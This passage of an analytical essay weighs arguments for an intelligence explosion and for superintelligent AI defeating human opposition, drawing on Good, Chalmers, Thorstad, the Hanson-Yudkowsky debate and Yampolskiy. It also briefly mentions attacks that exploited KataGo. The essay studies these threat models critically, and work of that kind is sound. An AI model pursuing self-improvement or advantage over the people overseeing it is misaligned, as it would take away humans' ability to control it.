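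In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same large set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on every type of task, as Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain. But the three species did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and causality, while the children did much better on social problems.

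This fits a cultural explanation, because culture depends on social skills. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* describes how imitation and teaching let people keep each improvement to a tool and build on it. The evidence that great apes imitate or teach is weak.

The equal scores on physical problems are not decisive. The children were toddlers, whereas the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Testing older children would not settle the matter, since they would already have learned a great deal from other people. The tasks may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get results largely comparable to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*).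 Tasks that hardly separate baboons from chimpanzees could easily miss a difference in general ability between chimpanzees and children.

Culture and intelligence may not be separate causes. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more opportunities to learn from others comes under stronger selection for all kinds of learning, including learning alone. But two species are a small sample, and they also differ in other ways.

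Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends judging generality by how much a mind learns instead of how much it knows, and that can include learning from others. Henrich's account would then explain how human intelligence wins, rather than offer a rival explanation. But the principle now compares groups, so a forecast needs to account for how many members each group has and how well they share what they know.

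Hinton expects machines to be very good at sharing knowledge. He told Lazarus that thousands of copies of a digital agent can learn separately and that each copy instantly knows what any other learns. A cultural explanation therefore gives no reason to expect people to keep their advantage over machines. If it is right, large numbers of connected systems are worth watching for, as well as a single brilliant one.

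### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity could design a better machine than we can, because designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could then design an even better one, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

The conclusion doesn't follow from repeated improvement alone, because the improvements could shrink. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, its successor is 5% better than it, the next is 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the human designers. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the human designers.

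In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the missing premise, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Proportionate increases can be measured only on a ratio scale, which requires a natural zero, and no measure of general intelligence has one. Chalmers therefore shows that the argument can use two other capacities in place of intelligence. The first is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in it bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. The second is a capacity we care about, such as scientific skill, that rises along with the first.

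This is an improvement, because a capacity such as the number of research problems of a fixed kind that a system solves in a month has a zero, and we can measure it before any explosion. But the argument now depends on the correlation between the two capacities. Systems trained narrowly for AI research might get much better at designing their successors without getting much better at other things, such as negotiation.

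The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the improvements would keep coming. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites a finding that doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Whether increasing research difficulty stops an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the difficulty increases. Suppose a system does research twice as fast each time its ability doubles, and the first doubling takes a year.

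| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the second doubling | Time for the third | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 7 months | Endless doublings within four years, on paper |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | One doubling a year |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | Progress keeps slowing |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress slows down only in the last. An 18-fold increase over roughly twenty doublings means that each doubling of chip density took about 1.15 times as many researchers as the one before, far below the threshold of two. The figure isn't strong evidence against Good, but it doesn't prove him right either, because a computer with twice the transistors doesn't necessarily do twice the research.

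A similar objection is that huge increases in computing power often produce only steady gains in performance. Whether the returns diminish can depend on how performance is measured. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the speed of their Go program can add about 250 Elo points. At that rate, the rating rises linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but each doubling also multiplies the program's odds of winning against the same opponent by about four. Someone who argues that intelligence grows too slowly for an explosion therefore has to specify a scale and explain why it is the one that matters for designing the next machine.

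Thorstad's other main objection, about bottlenecks, doesn't depend on the scale. If machines did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be at most five times as fast. Experiments that take months and factories that take years to build would set similar limits. A defender can reply that machines will eventually take over the remaining 20%. That would speed up the thinking involved, but greater intelligence can't always shorten an experiment.

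The economist Robin Hanson disputes a different claim, that a small team or a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky on this question. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve each other and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He grants that tools improve each other in bursts, but counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

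Douglas Engelbart came closest to running such a company. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. His team understood one of the century's most powerful inventions earlier than almost anyone, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

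Yudkowsky replies that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team to write and communicate, but the team still did the designing with the same human brains. An AI system that improved its own design would also become a better designer. Hanson answers that he doesn't see why AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

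The Engelbart case is a persuasive warning about small teams. LeCun makes a similar point about 2026 in his conversation with Manyika, dismissing the idea that ten people working in secret could build superintelligence. But the Engelbart case isn't evidence against a worldwide intelligence explosion in which many companies copy each other's improvements. Hanson himself observes that information leaks narrow the gap between competitors, and such leaks might also speed up the whole field.

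Models can help develop better models without creating feedback that sustains itself. A developer whose models write most of its code may still be getting faster mainly because it has hired more people and bought more chips. A test for such feedback would measure how long each further improvement takes when staff and hardware stay the same. If that time kept falling as the models did more of the work, it would support the first row of the table. LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time and thinks several conceptual breakthroughs are still missing, but this forecast doesn't measure the feedback.

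Even proof of an intelligence explosion would only give us a principle about how intelligence grows. We would still need to show separately that greater capacity leads to victory over others.

### Foreseeing success without foreseeing moves

Yudkowsky describes an observer who can't say what a much better player will do next but is confident about how the game will end. Suppose a strong amateur can guess a champion's next move 40% of the time. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is about 1 in 8 quadrillion. But if the champion's opponent is rated 1,600 points lower, the champion's expected score under the Elo formula is 99.99%.

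The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a gloomier conclusion. He thought that writers who tried to imagine a future with superhuman minds met "an opaque wall". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof of one part of this, that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligent system:

1. Suppose a person could predict its decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
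3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the system.
4. But a superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step claims too much. Someone who predicts all of a program's chess moves can play chess as well as the program does, but needn't match it at anything else. A person could also predict the program's decisions by running a copy of it, and nobody would call that person as intelligent as the program. At most, the argument shows that an unaided person can't predict all of the system's decisions in every field as fast as the system makes them. Many individual decisions are still easy to predict, such as a chess program's move when only one is legal.

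We can't reverse the argument and treat unpredictability as a sign of intelligence. A coin toss is unpredictable. A system less competent than we are may also surprise us by searching where we don't look, as a passage Yampolskiy quotes points out. The programs that beat KataGo were surprising in this way, even though amateurs could beat them.

For the positive half of the claim, that we can foresee success, we usually need to know what the agent wants and whether it is achievable. Even a superintelligent chemist could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We don't always need to know the final goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was meant to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. But this only supports a guess about an intermediate aim, and it doesn't tell us whether the aliens would defeat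 somebody who tried to stop them.

Within an established game, Elo ratings let the claim meet the four requirements about as well as any claim in this field. Outside such games, there is usually no comparable record. Someone who says that a superintelligent system will get its way may just be defining it as a system that gets its way.

Yudkowsky's idea of relative efficiency makes claims about unequal intelligence more exact. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some field, if the observer can't foresee a systematic error in its choices or estimates. The agent can still be wrong. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be 10% too high or too low, but an observer with no better information can't tell which. Similarly, a stock price may turn out to be far off, although ordinary investors can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. For actions,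 efficiency means that the observer can't name a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose.

We can test this without a contest. An observer records in advance whether each of 100 of the agent's estimates will prove too high or too low. About 50 correct calls would be consistent with efficiency. Guessing would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that high would mean the observer has found a bias and the agent isn't efficient relative to that observer.

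Relative efficiency doesn't require weights for different abilities, but it depends on the observer and the field. It also doesn't measure the size of the agent's advantage, which can be zero. An agent and an observer who have the same knowledge and reason equally well are efficient relative to each other.

Efficiency also doesn't guarantee victory. A chess program that starts without its queen may choose the best available move every time and still lose to a grandmaster. An efficient predictor playing matching pennies wins only half the rounds on average if its opponent chooses by tossing a coin. Efficiency implies only that the agent won't lose through a mistake that the observer could have pointed out beforehand.

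That assurance would be useful in a conflict, but it holds only for the kinds of situation the observer has tested. Attackers exposed KataGo's weakness, for example, by steering it into an unusual kind of position. Efficiency in ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence of efficiency in positions that an opponent has deliberately sought out. We could avoid this problem by requiring efficiency in the contest itself, but then we would again be assuming part of the outcome we wanted to predict.

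### Fire and its chemistry

Yudkowsky and Soares answer complaints about definitions by comparing intelligence to fire. A forest fire burns people whether or not they understand combustion, and people made fire long before they understood it. If Anyone Builds It therefore treats "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody yet understands well. The site's page on general intelligence also concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality.

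The reply succeeds against the argument that superintelligent machines can't be dangerous because nobody has defined intelligence. It also answers part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale of intelligence, since a machine could do enormous harm without having a place on any scale. For example, a machine that can design a lethal virus is dangerous however we weight that ability against its skill at chess.

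But the reply doesn't establish which general principle is true. People who knew no chemistry still knew that fire spreads faster uphill and with the wind, and that water puts out burning wood but makes burning oil flare up. They learned these principles, and the conditions under which they hold, by watching many fires. They could also recognise a fire and judge its size before it had burned anything they cared about. Nobody has watched a series of encounters between people and far more intelligent machines, so we don't know which of our expectations are right and which are as wrong as expecting water to put out burning oil.

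*If Anyone Builds It* uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict and steer the world. If steering the world includes steering it against human opposition, a machine with more of this ability than all of humanity wins by definition. A defender of the book's argument can avoid this by naming the abilities that would matter, such as finding flaws in software or planning a supply chain, and measuring them while the machine is still supervised. The debate would then be about whether those abilities are enough to prevail, and the prediction that they are could turn out to be wrong.
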